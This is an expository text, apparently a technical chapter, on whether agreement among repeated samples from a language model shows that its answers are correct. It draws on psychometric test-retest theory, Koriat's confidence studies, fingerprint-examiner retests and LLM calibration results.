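A new question with an agreement rate of 0.70 falls in the third row, so the system should report a confidence of 0.58. That figure is an estimate with a standard error of 0.05. Unanimous answers get 0.88. More samples per question wouldn't help much here, since unanimous wrong answers would mostly stay unanimous, but labelling more questions would make the estimate in each row more precise.

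With fewer labels, a smooth curve is a better choice than separate rows. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

probability of being right = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × agreement rate + b))

With a = 4.5 and b = −2.6, the curve fits all four rows closely and gives 0.63 at an agreement rate of 0.70. Isotonic regression also works with labels, in which case each observation records whether the answer was right instead of whether a second sample matched. It assumes only that the curve never falls, but it needs more data. When Zollo and colleagues compared these methods on their agreement data, isotonic regression did about as well as Platt scaling on their trained score and better on token probabilities.

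The raw agreement rate can't serve as the probability that an answer is correct, because it describes only how the model distributes its answers. A different temperature or a stricter grouping program changes the rate but not the information stored in the model. The rate also depends on how many acceptable answers a question has. McCabe and colleagues included a request to name a piece by Beethoven, who wrote several hundred. Ten sampled answers could all be different and correct, giving an agreement rate of 0.1.

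For the same reason, a conversion table holds only for the procedure that produced it, and anyone who changes the model, temperature, number of samples or grouping method has to fit it again. In Zollo and colleagues' results, the raw 100-sample rate differed from accuracy by about 4 points on maths and 14 on general questions, so a table made from maths problems would work poorly for trivia. Even within maths, when they fitted the token-probability relabelling on one set of problems and used it on another, the average calibration error was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the original token probabilities.

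Labels are most valuable where agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. Training the score on correct answers instead of pairs of responses lowered its calibration error from 0.119 to 0.064 on general questions, but only from 0.046 to 0.038 on maths. A developer can't tell from the agreement rates alone whether agreement is a good guide, so even a label-free method needs a small set of checked answers to show whether it is working.

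## Test-retest reliability in psychometrics

A person who takes the same test twice usually gets two different scores. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has a theory of how much that difference matters. The theory also applies to language models, and one of its basic assumptions fits them better than it fits people.

### Observed scores and true scores

Classical test theory, which Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out in a 1968 textbook, treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error:

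O = T + E

The error includes accidents of the occasion, such as a headache on the day of the test. The equation has no definite meaning until the error is defined, and *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) explains that psychologists borrowed their definition from astronomy. An astronomer who measures a star's position many times gets slightly different readings and can average them to remove the random error. Similarly, a person's true score is the average they would get over endless independent repetitions of the test.

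The word "true" is misleading here because averaging does not remove constant bias, so the bias counts as part of the true score. If a model gave 5 as the 50th decimal digit of pi in every run, its answers would contain no error in the classical sense, even though the correct digit is 0.

The definition also requires repetitions that people cannot provide. Borsboom and his co-authors point out that someone who takes the same test repeatedly learns, gets tired and becomes familiar with the procedure. That person's later scores depend on the earlier ones, whereas an astronomer can measure a star repeatedly without changing it.

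### Mr. Brown and the United Nations

Lord and Novick dealt with this problem through a thought experiment that the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld proposed in 1959. An interviewer repeatedly asks a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washing his brain after each answer. Mr. Brown is unsure how he feels, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. He remembers nothing between questions, so his answers are independent. The share of yes answers therefore estimates a fixed probability, which is his true score. If he says yes 70 times out of 100, the estimate is 0.70.

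Borsboom and colleagues call this a functional thought experiment because it gives the theory's central term a meaning, rather than arguing for or against a theory. Without it, the probability that Mr. Brown says yes would refer to a series of events that never happens. They add that truly independent observations of the same thing don't exist, although throws of a die come close enough that the difference isn't worth worrying about.

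Repeating a question to a model in a fresh context comes close to carrying out the experiment, with random sampling in place of Mr. Brown's indecision. The agreement rate over many samples therefore estimates a quantity that psychologists could define for people but never observe directly. The match is imperfect if account memory, a cache or a model update affects the answers. Repeating the question in the same conversation omits the brainwashing, because the model's earlier answers remain in its context.

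Mr. Brown's true score describes his opinion of the United Nations, and nobody would take it as evidence of the organization's merits. Likewise, if a model gives the same digit of pi in 70% of its runs, the 70% measures how consistently the model answers. This figure is easier to misread, because the question has a right answer and 70% looks like the probability that the model has found it.

### Measuring agreement between two occasions

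Since real people can take a test only a few times, psychologists usually estimate its error from many people who each take it twice. The simplest measure is the retest correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true scores, and equally large on both occasions, it estimates the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people:

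reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

A correlation ignores any change that everyone shares. Suppose five people score 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 on a test, and a week later they score 13, 15, 17, 19 and 21. The correlation is exactly 1, although nobody got the same score twice. An intraclass correlation (ICC) can count such a shift as disagreement. The version for absolute agreement is:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between occasions + remaining variance)

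In the example, the variance between people is 10, the variance between occasions is 4.5 and the residual variance is 0, so the ICC is 10/14.5, or 0.69.

Answers that fall into categories need a different measure. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement that would occur by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions twice in fresh contexts. It says yes to 90 of them each time and gives the same answer both times on 84. Two unrelated sets of answers with 90% yes would agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so 84% agreement is only slightly above chance, and kappa is 0.02/0.18, or 0.11.

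Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements on a rating scale more heavily, usually by squaring the distance between the two answers, so a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one. Weighted and unweighted kappa both measure agreement across a set of questions. Neither is defined for a single question that always gets the same answer, because observed and chance agreement are then both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

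### How long to wait before asking again

When people take a test twice, the first sitting can affect the second. Any such influence is called carryover. One kind is a practice effect, an improvement that comes from having taken the test before. Another is remembering one's earlier answers, which makes a test look more reliable than it is.

A longer wait between tests lets people forget their first answers, which is why Vul and Pashler's participants gave more useful second guesses after three weeks than immediately. But people also change over time. If someone's vocabulary grows between two vocabulary tests, real learning shows up as measurement error in the retest correlation. No interval removes both problems, so a retest coefficient means little unless the researchers report how long they waited.

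The interval between tests sometimes makes little difference to consistency. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, asked examiners whether a fingerprint had enough detail to identify someone. Examiners who saw the same print again repeated their judgement 92.2% of the time after about a week and 89.7% after seven months. Most of the inconsistency seen at seven months was therefore already present after about a week.

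When each repeat starts in a fresh context, the earlier answer can't affect the later one, so there is no reason to wait between them. A longer interval only gives the provider more time to change the model. Within a single conversation, carryover from the earlier answer can outweigh all other influences, as it did for Gemma 3 12B, which never changed an answer visible in its context unless it received advice.

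### What repetition gains, and where the gain stops

Averaging several measurements makes the result more reliable. If a single measurement has reliability r, the average of k equivalent measurements has a reliability given by the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of k measurements = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the sum of k scores. The true part is the same in each score, so adding them multiplies its variance by k². The errors are independent and partly cancel, so their variance is multiplied only by k. If a single score has a reliability of r = 0.50, the sum of five scores has a reliability of 2.5/3, or 0.83. Reaching 0.90 takes nine scores, and reaching 0.95 takes nineteen.

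Psychologists normally apply the formula to tests lengthened with more questions of the same kind, because asking one person the same question five times would mostly measure memory. Repeats in fresh contexts satisfy the formula's assumption of independent errors almost exactly, so a developer can apply it to repeats of the same question.

The standard error of measurement turns reliability back into points on the test:

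standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15. With a reliability of 0.91, the standard error is 15 × √0.09, or 4.5 points. The difference between two scores includes the error from each sitting, so its standard deviation is 4.5 × √2, or 6.4 points. If someone scores 104 one month and 114 the next, the 10-point gap is about one and a half of these standard deviations, which is weak evidence that anything about the person has changed.

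Reliability also limits how well a test can predict anything else. Psychologists call the thing a test is supposed to predict the criterion. For a university entrance exam it might be later grades, and for a confidence score it is whether the answer is right. Random error in either measurement weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = correlation between true scores × √(test reliability × criterion reliability)

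A test's correlation with an error-free criterion can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability, because the correlation between true scores can't be higher than 1. A test with a reliability of 0.50 can therefore correlate with such a criterion at 0.71 at most. Five repeats raise the reliability to 0.83 and the maximum correlation to 0.91.

The formula sets a maximum for validity but no minimum. An adult's shoe size is nearly the same every time someone measures it, so its maximum validity is close to 1, yet it would be useless as a test of vocabulary. Likewise, a very precise agreement rate can still be a poor guide to correctness.

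### A steady total from unsteady answers

Most published reliability figures describe whole tests, so they are little help in judging how stable the answer to any one question is. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions and has a 70% chance of getting each one right on each run. Its total will usually be between about 65 and 75, because its lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel. But if it takes the test twice, it will be right once and wrong once on about 42% of the questions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Someone who saw only the totals would overestimate how consistent its individual answers are.

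A reliability coefficient also depends on the group being tested. The run-to-run variance of the total in this example is 21 (100 × 0.7 × 0.3). In a mixed group of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is about 225/(225 + 21), or 0.91. Among closely matched models with a standard deviation of 3 points, it is about 9/(9 + 21), or 0.30. The run-to-run variance is the same in both groups, but the coefficient is lower in the second because the models' true scores differ less.

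For these reasons, a benchmark's reliability can't serve as a confidence score for a single answer. Such a score requires repeated answers to that one question, as it did for Mr. Brown. Even then, the agreement rate measures how repeatable an answer is, while the person asking wants to know whether it is correct. Correctness is a matter of validity, or whether a measurement captures what it is meant to capture.

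### Human confidence follows repetition

People seem to confuse the repeatability of their own answers with accuracy. In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), the psychologist Asher Koriat proposes that a person's confidence is an estimate of how repeatable an answer is, which the person mistakes for the chance that it is right.

In Koriat's model, someone choosing between two answers thinks of several considerations, which can be facts, associations or hunches. Koriat assumes there are about seven, each favouring one of the answers. The person picks the answer with more support and feels more confident the more one-sided the support is. This resembles self-consistency sampling, except that the votes come from separate considerations instead of complete attempts at the question.

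Suppose 70% of the considerations a person might think of favour answer A, and the rest favour B. If they think of seven each time, they will choose A about 87% of the time. At least six of the seven will favour A 33% of the time, but at least six will favour B only 0.4% of the time. When this person chooses B, the margin will therefore usually be narrow and their confidence low. The model predicts that people are more confident when they give their usual answer than when they depart from it, and that the more confident they are in an answer, the more likely they are to repeat it next time.

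Koriat had three students match 84 pairs of opposites in unfamiliar languages with their English translations. They did the task 20 times, on successive days where possible. He chose it because they were less likely to remember their answers than with general-knowledge questions. All three were 2 to 6 percentage points more confident when they gave their usual answer. The more confident they were in an answer the first time, the more often they gave it again the other 19 times.

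Three people is a very small sample, but a larger study found the same pattern in a quite different task. In *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* (2020), Koriat and his colleagues gave 57 people 132 true-or-false statements about themselves, such as "I hate to change my plans at the last minute". They responded to each statement five times, over two sessions at least two days apart, and repeated their first response 83% of the time. Their average confidence was 78% on statements where they never changed their response and 65% on the others, where they were about 10 points more confident in their more frequent response.

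The 83% probably overstates how stable these self-descriptions are. Participants knew they were seeing the same statements again and completed two or three rounds in one sitting, so some must have remembered their earlier answers. The study also can't show whether confidence tracks accuracy, because it had no independent record of what the participants were like. Someone could be sure they are easy-going, and say so five times out of five, even if their colleagues disagree.

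### Confidently wrong, twice

Researchers can measure repeatability and correctness separately by using questions with known answers. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), Koriat gave 41 students 105 general-knowledge questions with two options each, then gave them the same questions again after a short break. He deliberately included questions that tend to mislead people. A clear majority chose the right answer on 35 questions and the wrong answer on 13. The other 57 had no clear majority.

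Students were more confident when they gave the popular answer, whether it was right or wrong. Among questions with equally large majorities, confidence was 15.8 points higher for right answers than wrong ones when most students were right, and 4.8 points higher for wrong answers when most were wrong.

On the misleading questions, students were also more likely to repeat a wrong answer than a right one. They answered only 22.9% of these questions correctly, but gave the same answer twice on 83.7% of them, compared with 89.8% of the questions that most students got right. The repetition rates alone would therefore suggest that students were about equally accurate on both groups.

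Koriat chose the misleading questions for this purpose, so the study doesn't show how common they are in everyday life. The reversal in confidence was also much smaller than the normal effect. But *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* reports that researchers have found the pattern in some 20 different tasks. Most people answer ordinary questions correctly, so a feeling that tracks the popular answer usually tracks the correct one too. Koriat concludes that people have no separate sense of whether they are right.

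Koriat uses the same idea to explain overconfidence. On 36 of the general-knowledge questions, average confidence was 12.4 points higher than accuracy but 12.8 points lower than the rate at which students repeated their answers. On questions about which of two lines was longer, confidence was 15.9 points above accuracy and 7.1 points below the repetition rate. Confidence was closer to the repetition rate than to accuracy only in the line task. Koriat suspects that students remembered some of their earlier answers to the knowledge questions, which would have raised the repetition rate and widened the gap between it and confidence.

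People can answer correctly more often than they repeat their answers. Koriat takes the textbook rule that reliability limits validity to mean that reliability is practically always the higher of the two, but this doesn't follow when they are measured as percentages of repeated and correct answers. Someone with an independent 70% chance of being right on every two-option question would repeat only 58% of their answers (0.7² + 0.3²). Koriat's students, by contrast, were right about 58% of the time and repeated 83% of their answers, which is possible only if many of their wrong answers were stable. Memory of the first round may explain part of this stability, but beliefs they already held also contributed.

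### Fingerprints seven months apart

Errors don't always repeat when people are retested. Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, such as one left at a crime scene, with a print from a known person and decide that the same finger made both, that different fingers did, or that they can't tell. Ulery and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners about seven months after a first test, giving each of them 25 pairs of prints from that test without saying that the pairs were repeats. The researchers knew which pairs matched, so they could check how often examiners repeated their right and wrong decisions.

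| First decision | Right or wrong | Decisions retested | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | Right | 265 | 89% |
| Different fingers | Right | 470 | 91% |
| Same finger | Wrong | 4 | 0% |
| Different fingers | Wrong | 226 | 30% |

None of the four false matches recurred, but four cases are too few to support a rate. One of them came from a separate retest after three months. The 226 missed matches are better evidence. Examiners changed 70% of these decisions, compared with 9% of their correct decisions that the fingers were different. A decision was more than seven times as likely to change if it had been wrong. The two percentages come from different sets of prints, both of which the researchers chose to be challenging, so the ratio may not hold in ordinary casework.

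Re-examination exposed many more missed matches than it corrected. Of the 226 missed matches, examiners repeated the error on 68, called 97 inconclusive, judged the latent print unusable in 14 and recognized the match in 47 (21%). They also wrongly ruled out 24 of 792 matching pairs that they had not ruled out the first time. After adjusting for the mix of pairs in the two tests, their overall rate of missed matches did not change significantly, so replacing the first decisions with the second would not have significantly reduced it. The second decisions were useful because disagreement with the first could flag a possible error.

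A different examiner would have been a better check than the original one. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a second examiner would repeat a missed match 19% of the time, compared with 30% for the same examiner. By their calculation, rechecking every "different fingers" decision would cut the rate of missed matches that survive from 8.8% to 2.7% if the original examiner did it, and to 1.7% if someone else did. Much of the difference arises because some examiners miss far more matches than others, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be more careful than an examiner who has missed one.

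The study also illustrates why researchers disagree about kappa. On pairs from different fingers, examiners repeated 85.9% of their decisions. Most decisions there were "different fingers", so chance alone would produce 61% agreement, and Cohen's kappa is 0.64. Ulery and colleagues based their main results on the plain percentages, arguing that correcting for chance requires an assumption about how examiners would guess.

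The fingerprint errors were mostly unstable, while the errors on Koriat's misleading questions were mostly stable, probably because they had different causes. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to borderline cases, in which an examiner has to fit a gradual impression of the evidence into one of a few fixed categories. A slightly different impression on another day can then produce a different decision. Koriat's students relied on misleading knowledge that they still had when he asked again. Repeating a question can therefore reveal the first kind of error, but with the second kind it tends to get the same wrong answer again. Examiners repeated 92% of their "same finger" decisions on pairs they rated as easy or moderate and 69% on pairs they rated as difficult, but their ratings didn't predict which missed matches they would repeat.

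### Retesting language models

Psychologists now give language models the tests they developed for people. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to models and people several times. The models' scores varied significantly more than people's and depended more on the input. They conclude that models have no fixed, human-like personality. Low reliability can support this conclusion because a score that changes from one sitting to the next can't be measuring a stable trait well, but high reliability would not have proved that models have such a personality.

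*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) calls for three reliability checks when a researcher claims that a model has a psychological trait. The model's scores should stay the same over repeated administrations (test-retest reliability) and across prompts with the same meaning (parallel forms), and the items intended to measure one trait should agree with each other (internal consistency). The researcher also needs separate evidence of validity. Using a model to sort texts into categories requires less evidence, mainly good agreement with human coders or known answers.

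Repeating an identical prompt measures only how stable the answer is for that wording, so many of the failures that Lin describes would not show up in a retest. In one study, GPT-4's accuracy on a puzzle about false beliefs fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object in the story was on a box instead of in it. In other studies, models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts, and moral judgements shifted when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". A model could repeat its answer to each version every time and so have perfect test-retest reliability on both.

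Lin also warns against treating dependent observations as independent. A thousand runs of one model are like a thousand answers from one person. They can estimate that person's true score very precisely, but they can't replace a survey of a thousand people.

In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) measured reliability and accuracy on the same task. They gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 Americans who had taken part in a 2022 survey. The models had to predict how each person had answered two questions, one on whether vaccines are safe and one on how much confidence the person had in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. Each model made every prediction ten times in fresh contexts.

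The table gives the intraclass correlation across the ten runs and the rank correlation between each model's most common prediction and the person's real answer. The last row shows results for a conventional statistical model that used the same six facts.

| Predictor | Vaccine safety: ICC | Vaccine safety: correlation with real answers | Federal oversight: ICC | Federal oversight: correlation with real answers |
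|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Statistical model | – | 0.35 | – | 0.50 |

Gemini 3 Flash's predictions on vaccine safety were almost perfectly repeatable and GPT-5.4-mini's were not, yet both models predicted about equally poorly. Weighted kappa between predictions and real answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 across the models and questions. This measure also penalizes predictions that are consistently too high or too low.

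Unreliability explains very little of GPT-5.4-mini's low correlation with the real answers on vaccine safety. By the Spearman-Brown formula, combining ten runs raises the model's reliability from 0.60 to about 0.94, which limits the correlation to at most about 0.97. The actual correlation was 0.24, and removing the remaining noise with more runs would raise it only to about 0.25. These figures are approximate because the formulas are for averages and ordinary correlations.

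Part of the shortfall has causes outside the models. Six facts about a person don't determine their opinion of vaccines, and the statistical model didn't predict those opinions very accurately either. The respondents may also have been as undecided as Mr. Brown. If their answers had a hypothetical reliability of 0.70, even a perfect predictor of their true scores could reach a correlation of only 0.84 with those answers.

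But the models also made large, consistent errors. Only 4% of the respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that all of them would agree, but only 70% did. Claude's ICC on this question was 0.97, so its error was not due to chance variation between runs. Averaging more runs would not have removed the error, because in classical test theory it was part of the model's true score.

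The ICCs are high partly because Huang and Lee set the temperature to 0.2. A higher setting would probably have lowered them. GPT-5.4-mini's lower ICCs may be partly due to the low variance of its predictions, which was only about a quarter of that of the real answers. The same amount of noise lowers the ICC more when a model makes similar predictions for everyone.

Huang and Lee also varied the prompt, which a plain retest does not do. When they changed only how the profile expressed family income, between 5% and 20% of the models' most common predictions changed, depending on the model and question. Rerunning the original prompt one to two months later changed weighted kappa by at most 0.043, but the overall spread of predictions on vaccine safety moved closer to the real answers for GPT-5.4-mini and further away for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Huang and Lee can't tell whether the providers had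 updated the models between runs or the runs simply differed. They could see which way each model had moved only because they had the respondents' real answers.

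## How well disagreement predicts error

People's repeated answers are usually right because most people answer most ordinary questions correctly. Training is a further reason that language models repeat right answers more often than wrong ones.

### Why answer frequencies can match accuracy

In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of texts. Researchers call a model that has had only this stage a base model. This training minimizes a loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the word that came next.

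Suppose that on a large group of questions a base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 and the only alternative 0.3, but the top answer is right just 60% of the time. The average loss is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3), or 0.696. Lowering the top answer's probability to 0.6 would cut the loss to 0.673. Training that minimizes the loss therefore tends to remove the mismatch, even though calibration is not an explicit goal.

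In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) formalized this idea for answers grouped by meaning. They proved that a model's agreement rates are perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assumed that pretraining finds every such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn, which they supported with partial results but didn't prove.

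An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing its first word, how its own answers will be distributed. Otherwise it can't shift probability away from an answer it hasn't yet reached. It doesn't need to identify the right answer. It can predict the distribution for a question about the capital of France, but usually not for a problem that takes a page of working.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 combinations of model, answering style and question set, sampling 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the questions covered maths and trivia. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including the smallest. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, so even a weak base model's answers vary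 roughly in line with its error rate.

### What later training changes

The models people use have had more training after pretraining. Some of this training teaches them to imitate good responses, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. Other methods reward responses that people prefer or that are correct, and these affect agreement differently.

Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, on questions where its best answer is right 60% of the time and the only rival 40%. If it gives the best answer with probability q, its average reward is:

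0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The reward is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the agreement rate towards 1.0 while accuracy stops at 60%. A single answer is better on average, but users who ask ten times now get the same answer each time, so they lose disagreement as a warning sign for the 40% of answers that are wrong.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and one trained only to imitate examples were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on pairs of better and worse responses was much less so. This comparison covers only one family of models, but the wider literature is consistent with it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that training on human preferences hurts calibration even when accuracy improves. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the automatic graders used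 in such training often give confident responses higher scores whether or not they are right.

The damage is avoidable. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a training method that rewards the model for a well-calibrated spread of answers. It reports that after this training, semantic entropy was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Written reasoning can also make models poorly calibrated. When base models worked through maths problems step by step, they became underconfident: their most common answer was almost always right, though it often won by a small margin. Chat models that reasoned were underconfident on school maths and overconfident on competition maths. To test their theory's explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a base model's spread of answers from the question alone. Models whose add-ons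 predicted the spread well were also better calibrated.

### One hundred repeats per question

The theory doesn't rule out good calibration after reward training, and an early test found some. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions written to be hard for the GPT-4 models of the time. They asked four OpenAI models the same questions 100 times each at a temperature of 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy.

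Accuracy rose with answer frequency for every model. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model that got 43% of the questions right, accuracy and frequency were roughly equal. The larger models were better calibrated than their "mini" versions. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage instead, all the models overstated it.

Wei and colleagues grouped answers by matching their text, which would count "Chicago" and "Chicago, Illinois" as different answers. This may have lowered the measured agreement, making an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is.

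### Agreement and verbalized confidence

Asking a model how sure it is takes much less compute than asking the question ten times, so measuring agreement is worthwhile only if it adds something to stated confidence. Del and colleagues compared the two on 17 tasks with three mid-sized open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). They collected ten samples per question, each with a stated confidence, and randomly drew smaller sets from these. With several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over those that gave the most common answer. The combined score is the unweighted average of this confidence and the agreement rate. The table shows AUROC, averaged over models and tasks.

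| Signal | Samples | Maths | Science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalized confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Verbalized confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement rate | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement rate | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement rate | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
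| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Agreement predicts error better with more samples, as *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) also found. But in all three groups, it predicts error less well than verbalized confidence at the same number of samples. In science and technology, agreement across five samples ranks answers slightly worse than a single stated confidence percentage.

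Agreement trails verbalized confidence on average but does better on some tasks. On law questions with eight samples, it scored 0.668, compared with 0.594 for verbalized confidence. It also scored higher on AIME, a hard American maths competition (0.900 against 0.817), though these estimates are rough because the task had only 60 problems. The two were nearly level in physics and engineering.

Combining both signals over two samples works better than using either one alone over eight. In maths, the combination scores 0.129 higher than a single statement of confidence. Part of that gain comes from the second sample, and the gain is 0.108 when compared with verbalized confidence from the same two samples. In the other two groups it is about 0.045.

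Such a crude combination works largely because the stated percentages can break ties in the agreement rate. Two samples either agree or don't, so the agreement rate has only two possible values, and many answers tie. As with the flip rates, the AUROC is then one half plus half the difference between two rates, so 0.666 means that the samples agreed 33 percentage points more often when the answer was right. With more samples, the two signals rank answers more similarly, so each adds less to the other. The weights hardly mattered as long as both signals had some weight.

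How well verbalized confidence predicts error depends on how one asks for it. Six ways of getting a confidence score gave AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.74 on maths.

Long reasoning seems to make agreement a weaker signal of error. Del and colleagues compared brief and extended reasoning in gpt-oss-20b at equal total output length. Agreement was a markedly poorer signal with extended reasoning, while verbalized confidence held up. This is probably because reasoning makes wrong answers more repeatable, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports.

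### An audit with 265,000 samples

The largest test of agreement on hard questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), is also among the least favorable to agreement as a sign of correctness. In it, 53 people on a graduate computer science course put questions to three OpenAI models (gpt-4.1 and the smaller gpt-4.1 mini and nano), 50 times per question at a temperature of 1. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and the others from AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Several people often ran the same question, so Ding could see which errors recurred under different prompts.

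Ding measured how closely agreement tracked correctness with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. It was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, and ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Ding calls this weak, which is fair for some of the results but not for all of them. Correctness has only two values, and that limits how high the correlation can go. If a share p of the answers is right, and one ignores ties:

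ρ ≈ √12 × (AUROC − 0.5) × √(p(1 − p))

Even a perfect ranking gives only 0.87 when half the answers are right, and 0.65 when 17% are. The last column of the table applies this formula to Ding's figures. The results fit the range of 0.61 to 0.85 that *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calculated directly from the same data.

| Model | Questions | Mean agreement rate | Accuracy of most common answer | ρ | Approximate AUROC |
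|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 nano | GPQA | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| gpt-4.1 mini | GPQA | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| gpt-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | GPQA | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| gpt-4.1 | GPQA | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| gpt-4.1 nano | AIME | 0.39 | 23% | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| gpt-4.1 mini | AIME | 0.46 | 24% | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| gpt-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | AIME | 0.61 | 44% | 0.58 | 0.84 |
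| gpt-4.1 | AIME | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 | 0.74 |

Agreement separates right from wrong answers much better on AIME than on four-option multiple-choice questions, probably partly because of the answer format. Two random guesses match a quarter of the time with four options but only once in a thousand times with AIME's thousand possible answers, so agreement on AIME is usually not due to chance.

The largest model, gpt-4.1, agreed with itself most on GPQA, but this agreement was a weak sign that its answers were correct. Its agreement rate was at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and accepting only those answers would have lowered its error rate from 52% to 48%. The same threshold would have lowered gpt-4.1 mini's error rate from 48% to 36%, or from 42% to 28% when the model wrote out its reasoning.

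Nobody had recorded which version of each model the course used, so Ding repeated the comparison with dated versions on 48 GPQA questions. The larger model again had the higher agreement rate (0.89 against 0.82), though both models were 48% accurate. The difference in how well agreement tracked correctness shrank, and was too small to be significant with so few questions. The evidence that gpt-4.1 is overconfident on GPQA is therefore stronger than the evidence that its agreement ranks answers worse than the smaller model's does.

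Ding also compared agreement with other signals from gpt-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for verbalized confidence and 0.19 for P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. This ordering is the reverse of Del and colleagues', but the uncertainty is far larger than the differences. The program could also read a stated confidence for only 39 of the questions.

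### The order of the options

A model that favours option C for its position will choose it repeatedly, just as it would if it were confident in the option's content. To test for this, Ding took 48 GPQA questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the four letters, and ran each question 50 times in its original option order and in two shuffled orders.

The content of the most common answer stayed the same across different orders of the options on only 35% of the questions for gpt-4.1 mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of its content, while an unbiased model would choose it about 25% of the time. A high agreement rate from a single fixed order can therefore hide an answer that would change if the options were rearranged.

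Accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. Ding links this to position bias, but a bias against D can't explain the drop alone, because a quarter of the right answers were already at D in the original order. Chance may have contributed, since the margins of error overlap.

Anyone using multiple-choice questions can shuffle the options for each sample, as Vo and colleagues did in their test with random digits. If the model tends to pick a certain position, its answers will then disagree, so the agreement rate will be lower and will depend more on the content of the answer.

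### The same mistakes from another company's models

Ding ran a smaller check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, had an average agreement rate of 0.94. It reached at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at the same threshold was 20%, and agreement correlated much more strongly with correctness (ρ of 0.74, against 0.44 for Opus). Overall, Sonnet was right on 63% of the questions and Opus on 58%, a difference of about two questions.

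The larger model in each family was thus more consistent but not more accurate. Two families and one set of questions are too few to show a general pattern, and the SimpleQA results suggest the opposite, since the larger models were better calibrated there.

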